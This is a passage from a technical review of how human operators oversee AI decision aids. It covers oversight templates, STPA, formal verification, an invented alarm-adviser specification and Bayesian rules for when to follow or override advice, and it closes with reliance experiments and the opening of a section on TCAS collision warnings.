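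Gaube and colleagues turn the framework into a template and fill it in for air traffic control. The AI tools in their example forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict collisions and recommend routes that avoid them. Suppose that the software recommends turning an aircraft left to keep it clear of another, and the controller has just heard a pilot report a storm on that side. The template gives the controller these options:

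- accept the recommendation;
- override it and use their own judgement;
- modify it, for example by choosing a smaller turn;
- check with a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff;
- turn off that AI function for a while and work manually;
- escalate the problem to technical support, or log it for later.

This is much more informative than "controller reviews recommendation", but it still leaves gaps. One entry gives both controllers and supervisors the authority to disable a malfunctioning system, while a later one assigns decisions about switching systems on and off to supervisors. The template lists unclear responsibilities between the two as a risk. It also sets no deadline for answering a recommendation and no default if the controller doesn't answer, although Gaube and colleagues note that aircraft can't be parked in mid-air. If the controller is busy with another conflict, both aircraft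 will presumably stay on course.

The same team also filled in the template for hiring, insulin pumps and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down the roles revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. All four examples come from the paper's co-authors, so they are evidence that experts can complete the template and learn something from it. The team didn't test whether the template makes oversight more effective.

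### How much the person's answer can change

Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by a different criterion, taken from the theory of computation. They treat the AI as an oracle machine, a program that can pause and put a question to an outside source. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if the answer can change which result comes out. The option to stop the program doesn't count. This gives three main classes, which they illustrate with a route planner:

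- **Trivial monitoring:** no question is real. The program proposes one route, and the driver can only take it or leave it.
- **Endpoint action:** the program asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result. The driver picks from a list of routes labelled "fastest", "most fuel efficient" and so on. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction:** the program asks several real questions, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and after some questions about dates and luggage the program may suggest taking the train. This is a Turing reduction.

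The classes are a good test of promises about human control. If a developer promises meaningful human involvement but the operator can only proceed or stop, the operator can't correct anything. The documented class may also differ from how the system is used. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score could itself be a "solely automated" decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The lender's employee appeared to have an endpoint action but in effect only passed the score along.

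For an operator model, though, the classification leaves out too much. In the mathematics, the oracle answers instantly, so it has no deadline and cannot fail to respond. A rule that requires approval and a rule that allows a veto both count as trivial monitoring, even though they have opposite defaults when the operator doesn't respond. The class also depends on what counts as the result. A radiologist who ignores a mark still has to make a diagnosis, so the arrangement is trivial monitoring if the result is the mark and endpoint action if it is the diagnosis. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people are not abstract oracles. Twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are roughly equivalent mathematically to one choice among 2²⁰ options (about a million), but nobody could make that single choice.

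They favour involved interaction where possible, because it gives people more influence and more chances to spot a problem. But they claim it brings an "unavoidable trade-off" between legal responsibility and technical explainability. Each answer changes what the program does next and each question changes how the person thinks, so they argue that it may be impossible to tell afterwards whose contribution caused the harm, even with a full log. A single decision at the end is much easier to attribute.

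The difficulty is real, but the argument doesn't show that it is unavoidable. A crucial step equates predicting what a system will do with explaining what it did. Nobody can predict a whole chess game from the first move, but someone with the record can work out how one player lost. The paper defines an oracle machine as deterministic, so an investigator with all the person's answers can rerun the program, change one answer and see whether the result changes. With a language model, the investigator would also need the record of its random choices. The investigator still can't rerun the person, who might have answered the later questions differently, so this part of the problem remains.

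The legal half of the claim is weaker still. Chiodo and colleagues say that poor explainability causes the gap in responsibility, so the two problems get worse together rather than trading off. Courts can also assign responsibility without a full causal explanation. The paper cites a 2006 British case about workers with asbestos-related cancer, in which the judges divided liability among employers by share of exposure because nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. Other researchers have tried to measure the human share of responsibility directly, as in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). A simple arrangement can also make it easy to blame the wrong party. Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber car as trivial monitoring, and only its driver faced criminal liability, although Uber hadn't programmed the system to recognise a jaywalker.

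Their argument supports the practical rule that the more exchanges an operator has with the system, the more the log must contain, including what was on the screen before each answer.

### Finding unsafe paths by hand: STPA

Once the structure is on paper, an analyst can look for paths through it that end in harm. One method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Leveson (2013), in *STPA Primer*, contrasts its basis in systems theory with older methods based on reliability theory. STPA therefore also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, draws the basic unit as a loop in which a controller, either a person or a program, acts on a process, receives feedback, and chooses the next action according to its model of the process.

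The analyst first names the losses to prevent and draws the control loops, then lists the unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because someone omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, continues it for too long, or stops it too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen.

The original loop had no detail specific to people. *Engineering for Humans* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2016), a set of slides on joint work between MIT and General Motors, adds some. It divides the operator's beliefs into those about the state of the process, how the process behaves, and the surroundings, then covers how the operator updates these beliefs and chooses an action. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied the extension to Air France 447, the airliner that stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. They wanted to understand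 why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the person taking it.

Take an invented gas plant with an alarm adviser. When the pressure in a vessel passes 9 bar, the adviser recommends how far to cut the feed, and the control-room operator decides. One unsafe control action is that the operator leaves the feed unchanged while the pressure keeps rising. The extension leads to explanations like these:

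| Part of the operator model | Possible explanation | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the state | The operator thinks the pressure is steady because the reading has frozen. | Show the age of each reading. |
| Belief about behaviour | The operator expects another warning if the pressure keeps rising, but the adviser warns only once. | Add a second warning at 10 bar. |
| Belief about the surroundings | The operator thinks technicians are testing the sensor. | Show current maintenance work beside the alarm. |
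| Updating | The advice vanishes when the operator acknowledges the alarm. | Keep it on screen until the pressure falls. |
| Choice of action | The operator believes the warning but expects blame for lost production. | Give operators written authority to cut the feed. |

Better training in how to read the display would not address the last row. The method can also compare designs before anyone builds them. In the 2017 MIT thesis *Engineering for humans*, France applied it to four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation.

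STPA can show that a design, as drawn, contains an unsafe path, which the engineer can then remove, but it can't prove that the design is safe. It doesn't estimate how often operators will take an unsafe path, so the engineer won't know from it whether a frozen reading would mislead one operator in two or one in a thousand. Its list of unsafe paths may also be incomplete. The *STPA Handbook* says that including software and operators will capture all potential causes of a loss, but Harrington warns in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2025 thesis supervised by Leveson, that analysts with little training in human factors may miss critical interactions. Harrington proposes a process to help them and demonstrates it on a single case, home laboratory tests.

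The drawing can also mislead. The France and Thomas extension puts the person at the top of the control hierarchy. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) describes this placement as suitable for supervision. The placement fits an operator who directs the plant and receives advice, but fits less well if the software and the operator can both move the same valve.

### Checking every path by software

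*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2013 review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes how a program can search through far more paths than an analyst can. An engineer describes the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them, then adds a task model, which breaks the operator's goals down into single actions and specifies when the operator may take each one. The program, called a model checker, explores every state the combined model can reach. If it finds a forbidden state, it lists the steps that led there.

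One of their examples is a car with cruise control approaching a traffic light. The safety rule is

AG ¬(at the intersection ∧ light is red ∧ car has not stopped),

where AG means "in every state on every path", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The checker found a violation. The driver sets the cruise control, then speeds up to get ahead of a merging car and stays at the higher speed. The light turns red, and the driver takes their foot off the accelerator. The car slows down, but only to the cruise speed, and it runs the light. Nobody had programmed a deliberate error into the driver's behaviour.

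Some models also include the operator's thinking. In one model of air traffic control, the controller scans the display, classifies what they see, decides and acts. The checker determines whether a fault at one of these stages could leave a real conflict unresolved, create a new one, or lead the controller to resolve a conflict that doesn't exist. This can help locate the cause of an error, but the model applies only to air traffic control. A more general approach reproduced the familiar mistake of taking the money from a cash machine and leaving the card behind. The researchers then proved that a machine which returns the card first prevents this mistake.

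Such a proof is stronger than anything STPA can offer because it covers every path in the model. But it doesn't apply if real drivers do something the task model doesn't allow. Engineers can insert errors into the model, usually up to a fixed number, and then prove that the system stays safe despite, for example, any two slips. The proof doesn't show how likely two slips are, or whether a tired operator will make five. Bolton and colleagues found little or no work on deriving workload, trust or timing from these analyses.

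The other limit is the model's size. If each alarm in a control room can be off, new or acknowledged, twenty alarms have 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion, before the model includes any plant equipment or operators. Engineers can shrink the search, but they usually have to simplify the system too. Bolton and colleagues therefore suggest using the checker to find rare, dangerous situations and then testing those with real people.

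For the invented alarm adviser, suppose that the software pages the shift supervisor if the operator hasn't responded within three minutes. An engineer might check the rule

AG ¬(three minutes have passed ∧ operator has not responded ∧ supervisor has not been paged).

If every new alarm restarts a shared countdown, the checker will find a path on which alarms keep arriving and the page never goes out. Giving each alarm its own countdown fixes this. An analyst could easily miss the flaw, because the design works with one alarm at a time and fails only when the operator is busiest.

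### A specification for the alarm adviser

The first alarm sounds at 9 bar, and an independent safety system closes the feed at 11 bar. The pressure can rise by at most 0.25 bar a minute, so it takes at least eight minutes to reach 11 bar. Cutting the feed takes three minutes to work, so in the fastest case the operator has to act within five minutes of the alarm. The adviser may need one minute to produce its recommendation, which leaves the operator four. A technician needs six minutes to walk to the vessel and read the gauge, so in the fastest case the answer would arrive too late, even though "Ask a technician" would look like a sensible safeguard in a hazard log.

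| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The adviser recommends a feed cut when the vessel passes 9 bar. It can't move any valve. |
| People | The operator decides, and the shift supervisor is the backup. A process engineer reviews the adviser every month, and the safety manager audits the reviews. |
| Operator sees | Minute 0: alarm, readings from two separate sensors with their ages, and current maintenance work. By minute 1: the recommended cut and the readings behind it. "No advice needed", "adviser off" and "adviser failed" look different. |
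| Supervisor sees | A page at minute 3 if the operator hasn't responded, with the same information. |
| Open actions | Accept the cut, modify it, override it, compare the two sensors, call the supervisor, or shut down the vessel. None needs permission. |
| Time limit | Minute 5. Calling for help doesn't extend it. An operator who wants a technician's reading cuts the feed first. |
| Default | Software: pages the supervisor at minute 3 and warns again at 10 bar, even after an override. Plant: pressure may rise until the independent system closes the feed at 11 bar. |
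| Stopping | The operator can switch the adviser off at once. Only the supervisor can switch it back on, after the engineer has checked it. Nobody in the control room can disable the independent safety system. |
| Rules to verify | Each alarm has its own countdown. Advice stays on screen until the pressure falls below 9 bar. |
| Log | Every alarm, recommendation, screen state and action, with times and names. |
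| Still to estimate | How often operators notice, accept, modify or override the advice, and how quickly. |

A simple test of the page is to give it to an operator and an engineer separately and ask each what happens if the adviser fails at minute 2 while the supervisor is out of the building. Their answers will probably differ, because the page doesn't name a deputy or specify whether a failed adviser can still send the alert at minute 3. Each difference means the table needs another line.

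## Calculating when an operator should follow or override advice

The specification for the alarm adviser left open how often operators will accept, modify or override the advice. Bayesian decision theory is a normative model, meaning that it provides a standard for judging those choices. The standard is to choose the action with the lower expected loss, given the evidence for a hazard and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

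### The rule

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that there is a hazard divided by the probability that there isn't. A 2 percent chance of a hazard is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the hazard is present than if it is absent:

final odds = prior odds × LR(advice) × LR(own evidence).

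If the AI gives a warning, LR(advice) is its detection rate divided by its false-warning rate. If it gives no warning, LR(advice) is the share of hazards it misses divided by the share of safe cases in which it gives no warning.

The odds alone don't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. If the probability of a hazard is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a needless action. Not acting has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm compared with acting in time. Acting is therefore better when

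p / (1 − p) > cost of a needless action / cost of a miss.

Putting the two formulas together shows how strong the operator's own evidence has to be. The operator should act if

LR(own evidence) > (cost of a needless action / cost of a miss) ÷ (prior odds × LR(advice)).

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) derives the same threshold from signal detection theory, which treats the operator's evidence as a noisy measurement that tends to be higher when a hazard is present. The operator acts when the measurement passes a cutoff. A warning should lower the cutoff, and the absence of a warning should raise it.

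### A worked example

Suppose a hazard is present in 2 percent of cases, and a miss is ten times as harmful as a needless action. The AI detects 90 percent of hazards and falsely warns in 10 percent of safe cases. Among 10,000 cases, it warns about 180 of the 200 hazards and in 980 of the 9,800 safe cases. Of the 1,160 warnings, 180 are right, so the probability of a hazard after a warning is about 15.5 percent.

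With these costs, the operator should act whenever the odds exceed 1 to 10, a probability of about 9.1 percent. An operator with no other evidence should follow the warning, even though more than four in five warnings are false. The operator should override it only on evidence with a likelihood ratio below 0.1 ÷ (9/49), or about 0.54. If the AI gives no warning, the operator should act only on evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 44.

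Now suppose the AI degrades, perhaps because a sensor has drifted, so that it detects only 60 percent of hazards and gives false warnings in 30 percent of safe cases.

| Advice | LR of the advice | Probability of a hazard | Act if own evidence has an LR above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 2% | 4.9 |
| Warning, normal AI | 9 | 15.5% | 0.54 |
| No warning, normal AI | 0.11 | 0.23% | 44 |
| Warning, degraded AI | 2 | 3.9% | 2.45 |
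| No warning, degraded AI | 0.57 | 1.2% | 8.6 |

The same evidence can now demand the opposite action. An operator whose own evidence is neutral (a likelihood ratio of 1) should act on a warning from the normal AI but override one from the degraded AI. With evidence of 10 and no warning, the operator should do nothing if the AI is normal and act if it is degraded. The screen may look identical in both conditions. (A later section covers experiments on whether people notice.)

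Suppose a second sensor reads high in 70 percent of hazards and 20 percent of safe cases. A normal reading then has a likelihood ratio of 30/80, or 0.375, which is below the 0.54 threshold for overriding the warning. It lowers the probability of a hazard from 15.5 to 6.4 percent, so the operator should override. A weaker check might look abnormal in 50 percent of hazards and 10 percent of safe cases. A clear result then has a likelihood ratio of 50/90, or 0.56, which is just above the threshold, so the operator should follow the warning even though the check found nothing wrong.

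The rule's result also depends on whose costs it uses. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator and the system as a whole have the same costs, and that these don't depend on whether the AI warned. Real operators may not fit either assumption, as with the radiologists who felt legally vulnerable if they overruled the haemorrhage detector. If a miss after an ignored warning is twice as costly to the operator personally, the threshold falls from 0.54 to 0.27, and the operator will rationally obey some warnings that the hospital would want them to override.

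In the example, the formula gives a threshold of 44 without a warning and 0.54 with one, a ratio of 81. How rare the event is and how serious each error is change both thresholds by the same factor, so the ratio depends only on the AI's detection and false-warning rates. A tester can therefore measure how much weight operators give the advice without knowing how much they fear a miss.

### When the operator and the AI make the same mistakes

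Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the operator's evidence and the AI's advice are independent once we know whether there is a hazard. For example, when the AI gives a false warning, the operator's evidence must be no more likely than usual to wrongly suggest a hazard. This assumption often fails because both may rely on the same scan or sensor.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an example in which the value of the AI's advice depends on whether it adds to what the physician already knows. A disease affects 0.1 percent of patients. The physician and the AI each detect 70 percent of cases and falsely flag 1 percent of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5 percent, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1 percent. But if the AI only repeats what the physician saw, the probability stays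 at 6.5 percent.

When two sources share errors, both their agreement and their disagreement are weaker evidence. If whatever causes the AI's false warnings often affects the second sensor too, that sensor might read high in 60 percent of the safe cases where the AI warns, instead of 20 percent. The correct likelihood ratio for a normal reading after a warning is then 30/40, or 0.75, instead of 0.375. The probability of a hazard is 12.1 percent, so the operator should act. An operator who assumes independence will calculate 6.4 percent and override the warning.

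The general remedy is to replace the last term in the formula with the likelihood ratio of the operator's evidence *given* the advice:

P(evidence | hazard, advice) / P(evidence | no hazard, advice).

This is correct however the advice and the operator's evidence depend on each other, but estimating it requires records of cases that include both. Separate accuracy tests of the operator and the AI can't provide that estimate.

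Amin and colleagues also work out when double-counting makes advice harmful. In their model, the person and the AI each average a set of clues from a common pool, and the person wrongly treats the two averages as independent. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If λ is below one half, the advice improves the person's estimate however weak the AI is. If λ is above one half, advice from a weak AI makes the estimate worse, because most of it repeats evidence the person already has, which they mistake for confirmation.

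For example, suppose the person's clues are as informative as their background knowledge, and λ is 0.67. The AI has to be at least 0.68 times as precise as the person for its advice to help. Once it is about 1.1 times as precise, the AI alone does better than the person with the AI. Assistance is best only between those two figures, and that range disappears at an overlap of 0.75 or more. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap could never do worse with the advice than without it. The model isn't based on human data, and it concerns estimating a number instead of choosing whether to act, so the exact figures won't transfer to an alarm.

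### What the operator would have to know

To apply the rule, an operator needs to know the rate of hazards in the current setting, the AI's detection and false-warning rates in present conditions, the consequences of each choice, the strength of their own evidence, and how much their errors overlap with the AI's. No operator will do this calculation during an alarm. Someone can do it beforehand and turn the result into an instruction such as "a normal reading on the second sensor is enough to override", but they still need a source for the numbers.

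A single accuracy figure is nearly useless for deciding when to follow or override advice. In the example, a system that never warned would be 98 percent accurate while missing every hazard. The normal AI is 90 percent accurate, and so is an AI that detects 40 percent of hazards and falsely warns in 9 percent of safe cases. But a warning from this second AI has a likelihood ratio of only 4.4, so the operator should override it if their own evidence has a likelihood ratio below about 1.1.

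Separate detection and false-warning rates give the likelihood ratio of the advice, provided the rates still hold. For CINA, the haemorrhage detector, the clearance figures imply that a mark has a likelihood ratio of about 37, while the field figures imply a little under 10. With bleeds in 2.7 percent of scans and the ten-to-one costs of the example, a radiologist who believed the clearance figures would override a mark only if the likelihood ratio of their own evidence was below 0.10. Under the field figures, anything below 0.38 would justify overriding it.

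A confidence score can be more informative than a bare warning because it separates strong cases from marginal ones, but the operator has to know which population it was calibrated on. If a score of 70 percent is calibrated, 70 in 100 calibration cases with that score turned out to be hazards. If half of all the calibration cases were hazards, the score represents a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and in a setting where hazards occur 2 percent of the time, the probability of a hazard is only 4.5 percent. If the developer calibrated the score in the current setting, the probability is already 70 percent, and an operator who adjusts it for rarity will count the rarity twice.

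*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that some explanations contain no information beyond the case and the recommendation. A perfectly rational person who can see both gains nothing from such an explanation. Real people might benefit if it directs them to something they had overlooked, but they still can't learn from it how often the AI is right in cases like this one. In the experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent when participants received both explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of data, but only because they followed the mostly correct AI more often.

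The strength of the operator's own evidence is probably the hardest quantity to obtain. Operators would need to know how often a sign appears with and without the hazard, but many never learn how their past cases turned out. Researchers have to estimate the strength of this evidence from experiments in which people judge the same cases without the AI.

### How people weigh alerts

Psychologists had compared people with this standard long before current AI. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an alarm and its operator as two detectors receiving partly correlated, noisy information. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the alarm itself the best mix of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold isn't the best one for the alarm and operator together, because it affects how the operator monitors. A busy operator who gets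 too many alerts may check each one less carefully.

Meyer and Kuchar calculate how much the combination can achieve. They measure each detector's ability by d′, the distance between its average reading with a hazard and without one, in standard deviations. When the operator's and the aid's errors are independent and the operator weighs everything correctly, the best combined ability is approximately

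d′(combined) = √(d′(operator)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(operator) × d′(aid)).

The normal AI in the worked example has a d′ of about 2.56. Adding an operator with a d′ of 1 raises this only to about 2.61. With the degraded AI, whose d′ is 0.78, the pair can reach about 1.17, and most of that ability comes from the operator. Meyer and Kuchar find that combining the two helps most when their abilities are similar. When abilities differ widely, a small error in how much the operator trusts the aid can make the pair perform worse than the better of the two would alone.

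In the studies that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants usually moved their cutoffs in the right direction after a cue but not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the cutoff. In a simulated factory, participants decided whether to start production using a continuous reading and a red or green light. They gave more accurate lights more weight, though generally less than the lights' accuracy warranted. When the light was unrelated to the state of the factory, it still influenced their decisions.

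In the worked example, an operator who made only half the ideal adjustment (on a logarithmic scale) would have thresholds of about 1.6 after a warning and 15 without one, instead of 0.54 and 44. This operator would ignore a warning when their own evidence was neutral, even though the 15.5 percent probability of a hazard made acting the better choice. Without a warning, they would sometimes act on evidence too weak to justify contradicting the AI.

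An alert may change how carefully operators look, but simple signal-detection models assume that it changes only their cutoff. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which participants seemed to discriminate differently when an alert was present, perhaps because they paid more attention. If alerts do change discrimination, a tester has to measure the quality of the operator's evidence separately with and without a warning. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses the same kind of model to calculate how much the human should contribute to the outcome, and compares this with what participants contributed in an experiment.

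The most demanding recent test is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. In part of the experiment, the same radiologist read the same case both with and without the AI, and in one version the two readings were at least two weeks apart. The researchers could then estimate what each radiologist should have concluded from their own reading and the AI's probabilities together.

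The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Clinical history did. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that too little weight alone can only reduce the benefit of advice. The harm in uncertain cases therefore points to the second mistake. (They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.)

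This is strong evidence that neglecting shared information matters in skilled work, although it comes from one task and an algorithm published in 2019. It also suggests that telling radiologists to trust the AI more is poor advice, because those who gave the AI more weight but still counted the X-ray twice could become overconfident in an error they share with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to show the radiologist the AI's prediction.

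### Whether to use the advice, and how far to move

People often don't change their answer at all after receiving advice, but in the models so far, the operator weighs every piece of advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) proposes a two-stage "activation-integration" model, in which a person first decides whether to use the advice (activation) and then how much to change their answer (integration).

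Over 1,100 crowdworkers judged the periods of paintings, the cities in photographs, whether online posts were sarcastic, and people's income levels from census data. Participants placed a slider between two answers, saw advice, and could then move the slider again. The advice was the same whether it was labelled "human" or "AI". A participant counted as activated if they moved the slider by at least 3.5 percent of its length after seeing the advice. In the main experiments, this happened on 34 to 54.5 percent of responses to AI-labelled advice.

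Whether the advice was labelled as AI or human affected how often people changed their answers (the activation rate). With paintings, the rate was 52.3 percent for AI advice and 46.0 percent for human advice. With sarcasm, which participants thought people were better at judging, it was 34.0 percent for AI advice and 39.8 percent for human advice. Among those who changed their answers, the size of the change did not differ significantly between the two labels.

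Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted one regression to whether people used the advice (activation) and another to how far they then moved their answer. People who were confident in their first answer were less likely to use the advice and moved less. Confident advice made activation more likely. Each standard deviation increase in people's belief that the source was good at the task raised the odds of activation by about 28 percent, but had almost no effect on how far they moved.

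The distinction between the stages matters because operators who give advice the same average weight can act differently. Suppose two operators each estimate the probability of a hazard at 20 percent, and the AI's estimate is 80 percent. One always moves halfway, to 50 percent. The other ignores the advice half the time and adopts it fully the other half. On average, they give the advice equal weight. But if each acts only when their estimate is at least 60 percent, the first never acts and the second acts half the time. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (Shafti, Derks and colleagues, 2022) measured such shifts in 167 people predicting students' grades. Participants' errors fell significantly after advice from a good AI but not from a poor one. In a case like the example above, the average shift alone couldn't predict whether an operator would act.

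A smaller test on 37 dermatologists, who decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion, mostly supports the two-stage model. They changed their answers on about 30 percent of cases, and AI advice raised their accuracy from 67.6 to 74.0 percent. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to use the advice, but experience had no significant effect on how far they shifted their answers. The evidence that belief in the source matters is weaker. Its effect wasn't significant among the dermatologists. In a version of the painting task, its estimated effect was close to zero when participants were told the advice was 65 percent accurate, and negative when they were told it was 95 percent accurate.

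Activation also has a rather mechanical definition, because a participant who studied the advice and rejected it for a good reason counts as not activated, just like one who never looked at it. The model can predict that an operator won't change their answer, but not why, and the Moscow radiologists showed why an engineer needs to know the reason. Participants also answered without the time pressure of an alarm. Predicting delay and non-response takes other models, which the next section covers.

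### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

An operator who does worse than the normative rule may be following the AI too often or in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues provide a way to distinguish these problems, defining reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own first answer.

Suppose an operator and the AI disagree in 100 cases. The AI is right in 90 percent of the 50 clear cases but only 30 percent of the 50 blurred cases, and the operator is right in the remaining blurred cases. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers, which is the *baseline*. An ideal decision maker follows the AI only in the clear cases and gets 80 correct answers, which is the *benchmark*. Good judgement can therefore add at most 20 correct answers.

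Suppose the operator follows the AI in 70 cases, 45 of them clear and 25 blurred, and gets 66 right. Someone who also had to follow it 70 times, but chose the best cases for doing so, would get 72 right. The gap between 80 and 72 is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often. The gap between 72 and 66 is *discrimination loss*, which comes from picking the wrong cases. As shares of the possible gain of 20, they are 40 and 30 percent. Telling this operator to rely less on the AI would address the reliance loss but not the discrimination loss.

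Guo and colleagues tested the method by reanalysing three published experiments. In one, participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that participants relied too much on the AI when it gave explanations. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this caused very little loss. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind. In another experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from consulting the humans, which made the experiment a poor test of teamwork. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of important words.

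Researchers using this method must record the person's answer before showing the advice, and choose a benchmark that suits the application. When there are many different cases, they can't estimate the ideal choice for each one exactly, so Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper limit calculated as if the recorded outcomes were known in advance. They then confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate. The benchmark also depends on the payoffs. An operator who would be dangerous where a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm can still score very well in an experiment that rewards every correct answer equally.

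*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection to the advice itself, treating acceptance of right advice as a hit and acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. The two rates give d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and c, a bias that is positive when people tend to reject advice. Across ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and strongly favoured their own first answer. In 16 further conditions with explanations, neither measure showed a clear pattern of improvement.

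Berger and colleagues used the model to compare advice with another procedure, in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles disagreements. This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. The model correctly predicted which method would win in 37 of 41 comparisons, although this was a weaker test than predicting new data because the researchers estimated d′ and c from the same data. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice, since people working independently often made the same mistake as the AI. For a safety-critical use, an assessor should estimate hits and false alarms separately for cases where the AI gives a warning and cases where it doesn't, because an operator might be good at rejecting false warnings but very bad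 at noticing hazards the AI missed.

### When the operator can also check

The Bayesian rule above offers only two choices, to act or not to act, but a process operator can often check the plant again before deciding. Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, model this with a simulated plant whose state drifts randomly and causes a catastrophe if it passes 100. An AI warns the operator when it expects a catastrophe within two steps. The operator can't see the exact state, so they form an estimate, Y.

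After a warning, two personal limits determine the choice. If Y is below the lower limit, the operator continues and treats the warning as false. Above the upper limit, the operator stops the plant. In between, the operator lets the process run for one more step and looks again. Without a warning, both limits move towards 100 according to a trust parameter h:

new limit = old limit + h × (100 − old limit).

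If the limits are 60 and 80 and h = 0.5, they rise to 80 and 90 when the AI gives no warning. At h = 0, the operator ignores the absence of a warning. At h = 1, the operator never stops or checks unless the AI warns.

Venger and Dozortsev ran each combination of settings 200 times, with 1,000 steps per run. When dangerous states were rare and the AI never missed one, the best limits were a fairly bold 75 and 85. When dangerous states were more frequent and the AI sometimes missed them, full trust caused 0.11 accidents per run even with the most cautious limits. Reducing trust (h) to 0.4 brought accidents below the permitted 0.05 per run, and the best limits fell to 60 and 70. When checking was expensive, the best strategy was to stop the plant at 65 without checking.

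The simulation involved no human operators. It shows which strategies would work in an invented plant, and Venger and Dozortsev call the model "prescriptive". They link the two limits to the personality traits "apprehension" and "doubt", but nobody has shown that operators' limits follow those traits. The results also depend on the scoring, which rewards recognising false alarms and penalises stops but not accidents. Accidents are limited only by a cap of one per 20 runs, a rate that would be intolerable in a real plant. The model's most useful contribution is its mathematical form, which an experimenter could fit to data from people in a training simulator.

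An operator can also use the Bayesian rule to decide whether to check a warning before acting. In the worked example, an operator who acts on every warning from the normal AI has an expected loss equal to 0.84 needless actions per warning. If the operator first consults the second sensor and acts only when it reads high, the expected loss falls to 0.63. The check is worth making if the loss from checking, including any harm from the delay, is less than 0.21 of a needless action. But if the sensor shares the AI's errors, as in the earlier variation, the probability of a hazard is still 12.1 percent after a normal reading. The operator should then act whatever the sensor shows, so checking only wastes time.

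## Predicting whether an operator will act: pilots and collision warnings

A designer who knows when an operator should follow advice still has to predict whether the operator will follow it, and how soon. Aviation researchers have done this for collision warnings in airliners, and their work changed the software that produces the warnings. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) runs on fixed rules and is older than current AI, but pilots, like other operators, must choose whether to follow its advice. TCAS tells them to climb or descend but can't move the controls itself.

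### The standard pilot

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how TCAS works. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates how soon each could collide with its own aircraft. Between 20 and 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude, a voice says "traffic, traffic" so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory* 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The voice says "climb, climb", for example, and a display shows the required vertical speed. The pilot should then disengage the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

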